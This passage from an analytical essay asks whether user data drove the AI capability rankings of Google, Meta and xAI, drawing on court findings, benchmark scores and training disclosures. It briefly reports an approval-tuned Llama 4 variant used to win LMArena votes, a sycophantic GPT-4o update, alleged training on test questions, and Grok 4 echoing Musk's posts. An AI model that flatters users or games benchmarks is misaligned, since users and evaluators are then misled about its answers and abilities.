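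The court had considered an earlier version of this study and thought it might understate the value of data. The experiment took place on desktop computers, where Bing is close to Google in quality. On phones, Bing is much worse and gets 1.3% of queries to Google's 94.9%, so it has more to gain there. This is a fair objection to the market forecast, though the court had no comparable experiment on phones.

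### The remedy, and why it left out Gemini's training data

In September 2025 the court ordered Google to give qualified competitors the click-and-query data behind Navboost and RankEmbed at least twice, up to a limit to be set later. Google must also hand over part of its index data once. It can keep the ranking models it built from the data, and it doesn't have to sell its Chrome browser. The final judgment, issued on 5 December 2025, created a six-year framework, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google* (2025).

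Under the remedy, Google may not sign exclusive contracts to distribute its Gemini app, of the kind it had signed for search. AI companies whose chatbots look things up for users can qualify for the search data, because the court regarded those chatbots as potential competitors to search engines.

The government also wanted Google to share the user data it uses to train generative models, but the court refused. Google's witness testified that the company does not use click-and-query data in pre-training, the stage when its base Gemini models learn from huge amounts of text. Google had considered doing so and decided the benefit would not justify the cost. Testimony from Microsoft and OpenAI indicated that they didn't use such data for their base models either.

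Google does use what witnesses called "Search data" at a later stage, to train a version of Gemini to write AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. Nobody established in court what this data contained, how much of it there was, or how much it helped. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia also found no sign that Google's advantage in search had made its AI products better than its rivals' products. As of the hearings in spring 2025, Google's models had no distinct lead in factual accuracy or on other technical benchmarks.

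The government had the burden of proof and failed to show a benefit, but one may still exist. Google's decision not to use its search data for pre-training is stronger evidence against a benefit, because Google has more of this data than any other company, had good reason to use it, and didn't need anyone's permission.

### Does the reasoning carry over to language models?

Clicks are valuable in search because the task is narrow. The possible answers already exist as web pages, a click points to one of them, and the engine can reuse that choice for the next person with the same query. A language model has to write its answer. If somebody asks for help with a contract, their reaction shows whether they liked the reply, but it doesn't select a correct reply from a list. Another person's contract will also be different, so storing the answer would be of little use.

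A language model can also learn about a rare subject, such as the dishwasher fault, from a manual or a forum, even if no user has ever asked about it. Search engines use the text of web pages too, but a language model gets nearly all its general knowledge from such text. A developer with no users can collect much of the same text.

Language models are fairly accurate about subjects that appear often in their training text, but they are still weaker on rare ones, and they have no information about events after their training ended. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT at OpenAI, estimated in court that a bit more than half of what people want from it depends on uncommon queries. More conversations with users would not supply the missing facts, because people mostly ask about what they don't know.

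Developers work around this problem with grounding. The chatbot turns a request into a search query, a search engine returns relevant pages, and the model writes an answer based on them. Google grounds Gemini with FastSearch, which uses RankEmbed's signals and returns fewer pages than ordinary search so that it runs faster. Clicks by Google's search users therefore help Gemini find the right pages, but they don't change the model itself.

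This gives Google an advantage in products. OpenAI asked to use Google's search results for ChatGPT, and Google declined. OpenAI had quality problems with other suppliers and began building its own index. A benchmark that gives every model the same tools, or none, does not measure this advantage. Google could have the best chatbot for looking up obscure facts and still rank below a rival on mathematics or code.

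### Gemini's place in the rankings

Google released its first chatbot, Bard, in early 2023 and later renamed it Gemini. Google already had billions of users, but this did not make its chatbot more capable than OpenAI's GPT-4.

Google's chatbot had a much smaller audience than its search engine. Google estimated daily queries on 28 March 2025 at about 140 million for the Gemini app, 1.2 billion for ChatGPT and over 200 million for Meta AI. OpenAI estimated that in December 2024 ChatGPT had 85% of the American market and Gemini had 7%. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, agreed in court that 1.5 billion search users interacted with AI Overviews, but they count towards Google's platform reach rather than its chatbot users because they had come to use a search engine.

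In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro took first place on the Intelligence Index. Eight months earlier, ChatGPT received more than eight times as many queries as Gemini. If the number of conversations determined which company had the best model, OpenAI should have kept its lead. The Gemini app had about 650 million monthly users by autumn 2025, but many of them had arrived too recently to contribute much to a model released in November.

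By January 2026, Google's best model had slipped from first to third, perhaps partly because Artificial Analysis had just switched to harder tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro retook the lead in February, but OpenAI led again by April.

By late October 2026, Google's best model ranked behind those of both Anthropic and OpenAI. It was at least eight points below the leader on version 5 of the Index. Over the same year, the Gemini app had grown from about 650 million monthly users towards a billion, more than it had when Google led the ranking.

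Google's fall in rank as Gemini grew is evidence against a strong version of the data feedback loop, in which a growing user base raises a developer's rank. It is weaker evidence against a mild version, because rank is relative. Google's models could have improved because of their users while Anthropic's and OpenAI's improved faster for other reasons. ChatGPT also had more users than Gemini throughout, so OpenAI's rank above Google fits the theory. Anthropic's rank above Google is harder to explain, because OpenAI estimated that Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, had 3% of the American market at the end of 2024.

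The growth of Gemini's audience need not reflect the model's quality either. Google makes Android and has agreements with Samsung, Motorola and Lenovo to distribute or promote Gemini. The Samsung agreement took effect in January 2025, ten months before Gemini 3 Pro was released. Allcott and colleagues found that many people keep whatever search engine is set up for them. If chatbot users do the same, Gemini could keep gaining users while the model falls behind.

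### What Google can learn from Gemini conversations

Google's decision about pre-training doesn't show whether chatbot conversations help, because they are closer to a language model's task than search clicks are. Google tells Gemini app users that it may train its AI models on their conversations and that human reviewers read some of them. Users can prevent this for future chats by turning off the setting that saves their activity or by using a temporary chat. But Google tells organisations that pay for its Workspace office software that it won't use their content to train its general models without permission.

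Under the default rules, Google, like OpenAI, gets more casual conversation than professional work, so a growing consumer audience adds little material for the coding and knowledge work that make up half of the Index. Gemini could therefore have improved at what most of its new users wanted without rising in the rankings.

### Chips, researchers and money

Google has advantages unrelated to user data. It designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and trains Gemini on them, so it depends less than its rivals on Nvidia, the main supplier. This helps explain how Google caught up after a slow start. It doesn't easily explain its later fall in rank, since Google still had the chips in October 2026. Google also rents TPUs to Anthropic, which was ahead of it by then.

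Research staff are another possible explanation. In 2017 Google's researchers invented the transformer, the design used in almost all large language models. In April 2023, after Bard's poor start, the company merged its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind. Google rose in the rankings after the merger, but its search audience had been enormous all along, so the reorganisation fits the timing better than search data does.

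Researchers also left Google in 2026, and some observers link this to its lower rank. The timing is plausible, but a model reflects decisions and experiments from many months before its release, so a departure shortly before a launch could have done little harm to that model. Losing experienced people should matter more for later models. Rivals' progress could also have lowered Google's rank as much even if nobody had left.

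Search users do help Google even without training on their data, because they see advertisements. The court put Google's advertising revenue at more than $146 billion in 2021, three times the 2014 figure. Google can pay for chips, researchers and training runs with that income. But investors have given its rivals large sums too. OpenAI had just raised another $40 billion at the time of the hearings, and the court found that AI companies generally had access to plenty of capital. Search income made Google less dependent on investors, but it did not keep Google's models ahead of those from companies that relied on investors.

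## Meta: billions of users, a failed model and a recovery

Meta owns Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and among AI developers only Google has platforms with comparable reach. Meta's capability rank has changed much more than the size of its audience. In April 2025 it released Llama 4, a family of models that disappointed developers and lagged well behind the frontier. By September 2026 a Meta model had the third-highest score on the Intelligence Index. Over roughly the same period, the number of people who used at least one Meta app each day rose only from 3.4 billion (MarketBeat, *Meta Platforms Q1 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2025) to the 3.6 billion that Meta (2026) reported to investors in July.

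### A billion users of Meta AI

In May 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that the company's assistant, Meta AI, had a billion monthly users. ChatGPT had well under a billion weekly users at the time, so judging by these figures, Meta AI was at least a close rival.

People mostly reach ChatGPT through its website or app, while Meta put its assistant in the search bars of apps that people already had. Someone searching for a friend's account can therefore become a monthly user by accident. Meta's apps have 3.4 billion daily users, so fewer than 30% of them had to use the assistant once a month for it to reach a billion monthly users.

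Query counts are easier to compare. Google estimated that Meta AI received about 200 million queries a day. If Meta AI already had about a billion monthly users in March 2025, each user made an average of one query every five days. ChatGPT's average weekly user made two or three a day. Comparing monthly users with weekly users exaggerates the difference per person, but ChatGPT still received up to six times as many queries in total.

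Meta AI may be more popular than its weak showing among American voters suggests. Epoch AI cautioned that Meta is strongest in countries where WhatsApp dominates. Zuckerberg told investors in 2026 that people use Meta AI more on WhatsApp than anywhere else.

### Zuckerberg's argument for feedback loops

On an earnings call in February 2024, Zuckerberg said that a key part of Meta's plan was "learning from unique data and feedback loops in our products" (MBI Deep Dives, *Meta 4Q'23 Update*). He estimated that the public images and videos on Facebook and Instagram exceeded Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many developers train on. But he thought this initial stock of data mattered less than "the right feedback loops with hundreds of millions of people interacting with AI services", according to Investment Wiki's notes on the call.

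The argument also helped Zuckerberg defend letting anyone download Meta's Llama models. When investors wondered why Meta would give its work to competitors, he answered that the company typically has "unique data" and builds its own product integrations anyway (Meta, 2024). A year later he went further, saying that an assistant with as many users as Meta AI "usually develops a durable long-term advantage" (Fortune, 2025).

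He had some reason to believe this, because a similar loop works in Meta's main business. When people finish or skip a video, they show Meta's recommendation system which videos to offer next. Meta told investors in July 2026 that a new ranking model, which drew on more of each user's history, had raised the number of sessions on Instagram by 0.15%. It also said that better models of what users want, combined with other changes to its advertising system, had raised conversions (purchases and other actions that advertisers pay for) by 15.7% on Facebook. But choosing the next video is as narrow a task as ordering search results, and data on whether somebody finished a video is of little use for learning how to fix a bug.

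Sternlicht (2024), in *Mark Zuckerberg explained how Meta will crush Google and Microsoft at AI*, pointed out that Zuckerberg had not explained how user activity would become training data for Llama. Giving the models away also limited the user data Meta could collect, since people who run a downloaded model on their own computers send Meta no record of what they asked or whether the answer was good. The same applies to the free model described in Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open* (2026), which is small enough to run on a powerful desktop computer.

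### What Meta may train on

Meta said in its documentation for Llama 3, released in April 2024, that it had used no Meta user data in pre-training or fine-tuning. A year later, in its documentation for Llama 4, it listed public Instagram and Facebook posts and people's interactions with Meta AI among the training data, alongside licensed and publicly available material. Meta didn't publish the proportions, so outsiders can't tell how much of the training data came from users.

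In the European Union, Meta began training on this kind of data only in late May 2025, after a long dispute with privacy regulators. It said it would use adults' public posts and comments, along with their questions to Meta AI, and it let people object. Meta says it doesn't train on private messages between friends and family unless somebody in the conversation shares them with Meta AI. On WhatsApp, encryption prevents Meta from reading personal messages.

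Meta therefore has much less data available for training than the reach of its platforms suggests. Two people can exchange many WhatsApp messages without contributing any training data. In 2026 Meta also introduced an incognito mode for Meta AI conversations that, in Zuckerberg's words, "even Meta can't see".

Since December 2025, Meta has used conversations with Meta AI in most countries to choose which posts and advertisements people see. This makes the conversations valuable to Meta even if they never improve a language model.

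### The failure of Llama 4

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on 5 April 2025. It advertised a score of 1417 for Maverick, enough for second place on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one.

Meta had earned the score with a different model, an "experimental chat version" of Maverick. Meta mentioned this in its announcement, but LMArena later said the company should have made clearer that it had customised this version to appeal to human voters. The experimental version wrote long, chatty answers with many emojis. When LMArena tested the version that people could download, it ranked 32nd.

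The episode took place in the same month as OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o and has a similar lesson. Meta trained a model to win votes from the public, but this didn't make the model it released competitive. A developer that uses its audience mainly as a source of approval may get a model that pleases voters, like the experimental Maverick, rather than one that is better at programming or science.

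On tests with right answers, Maverick did respectably but fell well short of the best models. It scored about 50 on the version of the Intelligence Index then in use, against 53 for DeepSeek's V3 and 68 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google had released 11 days earlier. Gemini had an advantage because it reasoned at length before answering, but V3, like Maverick, did not. Developers complained of poor results, especially in programming. Some accused Meta of training on the test questions, which it denied. Meta also postponed Behemoth, a much larger Llama 4 model announced alongside Maverick.

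Meta said that it had kept user data out of Llama 3 but used it to train Llama 4, the model that failed. This doesn't show that the data did harm, because Meta had also changed the design of the models and its rivals had moved on to reasoning models trained with verifiable rewards. But access to billions of people's public posts and their conversations with Meta AI was not enough to keep Meta near the frontier.

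### A new laboratory

Zuckerberg reorganised Meta's AI work after the launch of Llama 4, which Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* calls "disappointing". In June 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a company that pays people to write and label training data for AI developers, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta also recruited researchers from its rivals, most prominently Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT at OpenAI and became the division's chief scientist.

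Meta seems to have made the Scale AI deal mainly to get Wang. Still, it is striking that a company with more than three billion daily users spent so much on a supplier of paid human work. OpenAI had also relied on paid labellers for InstructGPT.

Meta's spending on computers grew even faster than its spending on people. Its capital expenditure, which goes mostly on data centres and servers, was $28.1 billion in 2023. By October 2025 it expected to spend $70–72 billion that year, according to The Motley Fool's *Meta Platforms (META) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). Meta expects to spend $130–145 billion in 2026, and it spent $31.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026, more than in all of 2023. Some of these machines run advertising and recommendations, but Zuckerberg said a "substantial amount" of Meta's computing power goes towards training models.

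### The Muse models

Meta announced the new laboratory's first model, Muse Spark, in *Introducing Muse Spark* on 8 April 2026, a year after Llama 4. Meta then released three updates in five months. By July, Muse Spark 1.1 scored 51 on the Intelligence Index, level with the Chinese developer Z AI and nine points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to Artificial Analysis. OpenAI, Moonshot and xAI also scored higher than Meta, but Google did not.

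In September, Muse Spark 1.3 scored 62 on the Intelligence Index, behind only two Claude models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026). Based on the scores in Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), that put Meta second among developers, one point ahead of OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra and four behind the leader, Anthropic. But only Meta's partners could use the version that scored 62, so it doesn't strictly count towards a ranking of publicly available models.

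Meta's next model, Muse Wonder Full, was available to subscribers of Muse Code, the company's coding product. Chen (2026) reported in *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* that the model scored 56 in mid-October, two points behind the leader and three ahead of GPT-6 Astra.

| Date in 2026 | Meta's best model on the Index | Score | Top score | Meta's place among developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
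| July | Muse Spark 1.1 | 51 | 60 | joint 5th |
| Early September | Muse Spark 1.3 (limited preview) | 62 | 66 | 2nd |
| Mid-October | Muse Wonder Full | 56 | 58 | 2nd |
| Late October (version 5) | Muse Wonder Full | 50 or less | 58 | joint 3rd at best |
| November (version 5) | Muse Wonder Full | 50 or less | 65 | 4th at best |

Meta fell in late October because Artificial Analysis switched to version 5 of the Index, which changed the tests. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI took the top five places on the new version, and Google's best model came next with 50, so Muse Wonder Full scored 50 or less. Its gap to Claude Opus 5.5 grew from two points to at least eight, while GPT-6 Astra's gap to Opus shrank from five points to one.

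Version 5 gives more weight to private tests, so one possible explanation is that public tests had overstated the ability of Meta's models. But Version 5 also adds new tests of science and programming, and Meta's models may be weaker in those areas. Muse Wonder Full still had the best result of any model on questions about long PDF documents, according to Artificial Analysis.

Its rivals also kept improving. In November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reached 60. Muse Wonder, the version of the model that Meta sells to developers, scored 44 in Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026). Meta has recovered from Llama 4, but it has lost second place.

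### Did Meta's users help?

Zuckerberg said in July 2026 that the number of people using Meta AI each day rose by 60% after Meta rebuilt the assistant around Muse Spark, a more capable model. This fits the explanation that capability draws users, but Meta also redesigned the assistant at the same time, and the redesign could account for part of the increase.

Muse's results on factual questions show little sign of knowledge gained from users. Muse Spark 1.1 guessed much less often than its predecessor when it lacked an answer, but Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the share of questions it got right stayed roughly flat. With Muse Spark 1.2, the guessing rate fell again, from 38% to 28%, and the share of right answers fell from 41% to 38%, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). The scores rose because the models declined to answer more often, which a model trained mainly for users' approval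 would be unlikely to learn to do.

There is better evidence that Meta learned from a much smaller group of users. *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (Meta, 2026) says the company drew on "months of broad adoption" of Muse Code and of the API for its models. The new model was also better at programming and long tasks, which fits the idea that the kind of use matters more than the number of users. But Meta credited this experience with making the model easier to use, and didn't say that it had trained on customers' work or that doing so had raised any score.

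In 2024 Zuckerberg emphasised hundreds of millions of ordinary users, but by 2026 he described programming as an easier area to train in. He called it "an inherently digital and closed loop activity" and said its technical customers were willing to put in the effort to make agents work.

### Reach, and the ability to use it

Meta's user base was enormous before Llama 4, during its failure and throughout the recovery. Because it hardly changed, it cannot by itself explain why Meta's capability rank fell and then rose. Meta's leadership, research staff and spending on computers did change before the Muse models appeared, so the recovery is easier to explain by money and talent than by users.

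Defenders of the data feedback loop can reasonably reply that reach is useful only to a laboratory that knows how to exploit it. In the equation D = ηQ/μ, Meta always had a large Q (the amount of use), but before 2025 its η (the efficiency with which it turned records into training material) may have been very low. If the new researchers raised η, Meta's audience could have started to matter without growing. In that case, a rival that hired equally good people but had no social network would have recovered more slowly.

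As with OpenAI, the most direct test would be to train the same model with and without its users' data. Meta has published smaller experiments on training from user feedback but has not released such a comparison for a Muse model.

If platform data contributed, Muse should be unusually good at what people do on Meta's apps. Meta (2026) says that Muse Spark made Meta AI a leader in visual understanding, health, shopping, social content and local information, and Facebook and Instagram could plausibly have supplied useful examples for several of these. But the Intelligence Index barely covers these skills, so they cannot account for much of Meta's rise in that ranking. Independent tests of them, against rivals with similar budgets, would be more informative than Meta's own description.

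Meta began training on Europeans' posts later than on other people's, which created something close to a natural experiment. If training on posts helps, Meta's models should have improved more after May 2025 in languages spoken mostly inside the European Union, such as Hungarian and Finnish, than in comparable languages for which Meta already had the data. A better laboratory alone should have improved both groups by about the same amount.

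The reply also implies that, if Meta's laboratory can now use its data, Meta should gain over the next few years on developers that spend as much but have no social network. Meta did gain between July and mid-October 2026, but with the new tests and new rival models it was at least 15 points behind Anthropic by November. A few months of results on changing tests are not enough to show whether the prediction is right. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, doesn't count on reach to produce the best models. She told investors that Meta's distribution would let it offer valuable AI products to its users "regardless of whether our models are on the frontier".

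## xAI: a social network's posts, then a coding tool's records

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023. In March 2025 the company bought his social network X, formerly Twitter, and in February 2026 Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI. SpaceX renamed it SpaceXAI in July 2026, but this section uses "xAI" for the whole period.

xAI is a useful case because its data changed while its audience stayed about the same size. Until 2026 it had a social network's posts and its own chatbot's conversations. It then gained access to records of professional programmers at work, and its next model rose sharply in the rankings.

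### X's audience and Grok's

SpaceX first sold shares to the public in June 2026. According to its filing for the sale, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), about 550 million people used X or Grok, xAI's chatbot, at least once in the 30 days to 31 March 2026, and about 117 million of them used Grok's AI features. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users that February. Grok's audience was about an eighth of that, even though it was counted monthly, which gives a higher figure than a weekly count.

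Many of the 117 million probably use Grok lightly. Grok is built into X, so someone who asks it to explain a single post presumably counts as a user. Social Media Today reports that about 1.9 million people paid for a Grok subscription, which is less than 2% of its users.

X's audience seems to have been fairly steady. The company had claimed 600 million monthly users for two years before the filing. SpaceX's figure may be lower partly because SpaceX counted only people with accounts and tried not to count anyone twice for using both products. Between December 2025 and March 2026 the combined audience grew by about 6%, while the number of Grok users grew by 31%.

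SpaceX also reported about 350 million posts a day. The count includes replies, reposts and users' exchanges with Grok, and may include posts written by AI. In 2023, X reported 500 million posts a day, including 300 million quotes and reposts, so much of the 350 million is probably repetition.

### What Grok gets from X

SpaceX told investors that X is a "foundational distribution and data engine" for its AI products. The company believes that combining real-time access to posts with its computers and model gives it a "significant strategic advantage", because Grok can draw on current information and a variety of opinions.

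This is mostly an argument about grounding, the technique Google uses when Gemini looks up web pages before it answers. If somebody asks about an earthquake that struck ten minutes ago, Grok can find posts by people who felt it. The posts improve that answer but don't change the model. Fresh information adds little or nothing to a model's score on the Intelligence Index. In the index's office-work test, for example, the agent has no internet access and can use only the files Artificial Analysis supplies. SpaceX could therefore be right about the advantage even if it doesn't raise Grok's rank.

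Live posts can also make answers worse. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* reports that when Grok 4 came out in July 2025, users who asked for its opinion on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict found that it searched X for Musk's statements and answered accordingly.

xAI can train on posts as well as look them up, and X produces plenty of text. Suppose an average post is 30 tokens long and, as in 2023, two posts in five are original posts or replies. Then 350 million posts a day yield about 1.5 trillion tokens a year. If text of any kind were equally useful, xAI should have had little need for anyone else's.

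### Grok's rank before the Cursor deal

The first Grok, which xAI released in November 2023, trailed OpenAI's GPT-4 on xAI's own published tests. Less than two years later, Grok 4 narrowly ranked first on the Intelligence Index, according to Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*. Epoch AI's index ranked OpenAI's o3-pro first in the same month. xAI's lead therefore depended on the choice of tests, but the company had clearly reached the frontier.

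X had hundreds of millions of users throughout this climb, and its user base changed far less than xAI's computing power. xAI built Colossus, a large data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, and then Colossus II, which extends into Mississippi. SpaceX says it was the first company to run a single gigawatt-scale training cluster, which draws roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. SpaceX's AI business, which includes X, spent $12.7 billion on capital equipment in 2025 and $7.7 billion in the first three months of 2026. It took in $3.2 billion in 2025 and made an operating loss of $6.4 billion, so users and advertisers cannot have paid for most of the expansion.

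Grok fell behind even though xAI had more computers. Grok 4.3, released in April 2026, scored 38 on version 4.1 of the Index, 22 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. By then, xAI had enough hardware to rent some to two companies with better models. Anthropic had agreed to pay $15 billion a year to use xAI's data centres, according to Social Media Today, and Axios' *Scoop* reports that xAI leased capacity to Google too.

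Staff disruption may have contributed. xAI went through repeated job cuts and restructurings and had few business customers, according to Advisor Perspectives' *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition* (2026). Whatever the cause, Grok had fallen far behind while its own audience was growing quickly and X's was holding up.

### The purchase of Cursor

Cursor is an AI coding assistant that the San Francisco company Anysphere launched in 2023. Fortune (2026) reported that 67% of the Fortune 500 used Cursor, and that it generated 150 million lines of code a day for business customers. Annualized revenue was about $4 billion.

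In April 2026 SpaceX announced that it had the right either to buy Cursor for $60 billion or to pay $10 billion for the two companies to "work together", according to WTOP (2026). It decided in June to buy Cursor and completed the purchase on 14 August, paying with its own shares. The price was nearly five times what SpaceX's AI business spent on capital equipment in 2025.

The $60 billion price covered more than Cursor's data. SpaceX also acquired a fast-growing business and its staff, and it pointed to Cursor's "distribution to expert software engineers", meaning customers it could sell Grok to.

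xAI released Grok 4.5 on 8 July, about five weeks before its purchase of Cursor closed. The two companies trained the model together under their April agreement, so xAI could use Cursor's records before it owned the company.

### What a coding record contains

Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* says the model's training included "trillions of tokens of Cursor data", which recorded how people and AI agents worked with code and software tools. Cursor has published little else about this data, but the general form of an agent trace is well known.

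Suppose a programmer at an online shop asks an agent to find out why some customers pay tax twice. The trace might contain:

- the request, and the shop's code as it stood at that moment
- the searches the agent ran and the files it opened
- the agent's first change to the code, and the error message when a test failed
- a second change, after which the tests passed
- the programmer's objection that this change had broken refunds
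- the version that the programmer finally kept

A customer of the same shop might post on X that the shop had again charged tax twice. The post would show that something went wrong, but neither it nor any number of reposts would include the code, an attempted repair or the result.

The simplest way to train on the trace is to have the model predict each next piece of it, including both the agent's actions and the computer's responses. The developer can include the agent's mistakes as context without rewarding the model for copying them, so that it learns to recover from an error message. The developer can also train the model to prefer the programmer's corrected answer to the rejected one, much as OpenAI used labellers' rankings to train InstructGPT.

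The beginning of the trace can also become a reinforcement learning problem. The developer restores the code to its state before the repair, gives the model the original request and lets it try many times. The shop's tests, plus a new one for refunds, provide a verifiable reward. The model may then find a better repair than either the agent or the programmer did. Cursor says the records let Grok 4.5 learn from existing software and from the exchanges between developers and agents, but it doesn't specify which of these methods it used.

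By a rough calculation, only about 530 programmers could produce a trillion tokens of such data in a year. Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI’s Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026) found that Grok 4.5 used an average of 1.9 million tokens per coding task, so a trillion tokens would be about 530,000 tasks of that length. A programmer who gives an agent five such tasks a day, 200 days a year, produces 1,000 a year.

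That is certainly too low, because everyday jobs are shorter and the count probably includes text the agent rereads at every step. But even a number a hundred times larger would be only 53,000 people, or about one for every 10,000 users of X and Grok.

### Grok 4.5's scores

Grok 4.5 scored 54 on version 4.1 of the Intelligence Index, 16 points more than Grok 4.3. On the model's release day, xAI ranked third among developers, behind Anthropic and OpenAI. Eight days later, Moonshot's Kimi K3 moved xAI down to fourth.

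The gains were largest in coding and in multi-step office tasks carried out by an agent. On Artificial Analysis's Coding Agent Index, which is based on three programming tests, Grok 4.5 scored 76, one point behind Claude Fable 5, while it remained six points behind on the broader Index. This is the pattern to expect if a model learns from programmers' work.

The scores for Grok 4.5 and its successors look erratic unless they are sorted by Index version. The dates of the July and August results determine their version numbers.

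| Model | Released in 2026 | Index version | Score | Top score on that version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | April | 4.1 | 38 | 60 |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July | 4.1 | 54 | 60 |
| Grok 4.5, rescored | | 4.1.1 | 56 | 63 |
| Grok 4.6 | August | 4.1.1 | 61 | 63 |
| Grok 4.6, rescored | | 5.0.1 | 31 | 65 |
| Grok 4.7 | 21 September | 5.0.1 | 35 | 65 |

Grok 4.5's score on the Index rose two points in August, though the model itself had not changed, after Artificial Analysis (2026) improved the models that grade some of the answers. Its 16-point gain over Grok 4.3 is a fair comparison when both are scored on the same version of the Index. The size of that gain still partly reflects the choice of tests, because in June Artificial Analysis had shifted the Index towards agentic tasks, where Grok 4.5 improved most.

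### What else changed with Grok 4.5

xAI changed so much at once that Cursor's records are only one candidate for the cause. Musk said that Grok 4.5 has 1.5 trillion parameters, three times as many as its predecessor. xAI has not formally disclosed the figure, and Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.5* lists the model's size as unknown, but the larger model in Musk's remark is definitely Grok 4.5.

Three times the parameters does not necessarily mean three times the training compute, because Grok 4.5 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Still, the factual tests suggest that size had an effect. Grok 4.5 answered 52% of Artificial Analysis's factual questions correctly, up from 35% for Grok 4.3, and a model would be unlikely to learn so many general facts from records of bug fixes. When it did not know the answer, Grok 4.5 guessed in 54% of cases, up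 from 25% for Grok 4.3. Artificial Analysis has seen this combination of more knowledge and more confidence in many larger models.

xAI trained Grok 4.5 on tens of thousands of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (2026). Cursor says the two companies deliberately used a broader mix of training data than it had used for its own coding model, Composer 2.5, including research papers, problems in science and mathematics, and other professional work.

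Grok 4.5 also trained on new reinforcement learning problems, and Cursor says many of them had to be hard enough that even the best models failed. Engineers specified each problem and a way to check the solution, and large groups of AI agents built, tested and refined the environment where the model would attempt it. Some of these environments would have taken hundreds of engineers months to build. They covered office work as well as software, which could explain why Grok 4.5 also got the top score on a test of banking customer service, a job Cursor's customers rarely give it.

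These problems, rather than the traces, could plausibly explain the gain in coding, and the agents could have built them without any customers. Cursor says it built them because models, as they improve, stop learning anything new from existing tasks. Its collection of professional coding records, one of the largest in the world, apparently did not contain enough hard problems.

Cursor brought engineers as well as data. They had already trained coding models of their own, and their experience could have improved Grok even without customers' data. Cursor's customers can also choose models from other developers, and the company hasn't said which models produced the outputs in the records it used. If some of those outputs came from stronger rival models, Grok 4.5's training was partly distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, and the programmers' own contribution was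 smaller.

Grok was also improving before Cursor helped. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Grok 4.3 scored 321 points higher than its predecessor on GDPval-AA, a test of office tasks. On the usual Elo scale, that difference means the newer model should win about 86% of direct comparisons. xAI could therefore greatly improve Grok's performance on agentic tasks with the data it already had.

Rivals made similar progress at the same time. Artificial Analysis reported that only Anthropic and OpenAI had a model above 50 on the Index at the start of June 2026, and that six developers did by mid-July. Moonshot's Kimi K3, trained without Cursor's records, scored three points higher than Grok 4.5. Better training methods that spread through the industry may have raised all of these developers' scores, in which case xAI would have gained part of its 16 points without Cursor's records.

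Cursor found that it had accidentally included an earlier copy of its code base in Grok 4.5's training data. Its in-house coding test, CursorBench, draws on that code, so the model had an unfair advantage of unknown size. Cursor left the CursorBench result out of its comparison and removed the code from the data for later models. The Intelligence Index doesn't include CursorBench, so this leak didn't affect the 54 points. But records of work on publicly available software could also contain solutions to public tests, and those would be harder to spot.

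### Grok 4.6 and Grok 4.7

Grok 4.6 followed in August. It scored 61, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and two points behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). This put xAI joint second among developers, four months after it released Grok 4.3. Axios described xAI and Meta as having returned from AI's "second tier".

xAI released Grok 4.7 on 21 September. It and Cursor again changed several things together. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) describes a new and larger base model and a longer run of reinforcement learning, weighted towards problems that take many hours. The model improved on Grok 4.6 in all eight of the tests for which xAI published both models' scores.

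xAI's rank still fell. In November, Grok 4.7 scored 35 and Grok 4.6 scored 31 on version 5.0.1 of the Index, according to Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI*, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all had better models, so xAI ranked fifth at best.

Rivals had released new models since August, but the harder tests also revealed a weakness in Grok that the old ones had missed. In Terminal-Bench, an agent completes jobs by typing commands into a computer. Grok 4.6 scored 88.4% on version 2.1, level with the leaders. On version 4.0, which has much longer jobs, it scored 20.3%, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which had tied with it on the Intelligence Index, scored 37.3%. Grok 4.7 reached 38%, still far below Claude Fable 5.1's 57.9%.

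This counts against the idea that Cursor's records had brought xAI to the frontier, because the weakness was in software work, where those records should have helped most. Even on CursorBench, which the company had updated since the leak, Grok 4.7 scored 46.3%, compared with 51.8% for Claude Fable 5.1. One possible reason is that most customers' jobs are short, so their records contain few examples of an agent keeping to a plan for hours.

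Coding records may also go stale quickly, which would mean a high μ, the rate of loss in the equation D = ηQ/μ. If they age as fast as Cursor's remark about existing tasks implies, xAI needs a steady supply of new records from difficult tasks. It now owns a tool that can provide them, but only if professionals trust Grok with their hardest jobs even though the tool also offers rivals' models.

### Kind of use and number of users

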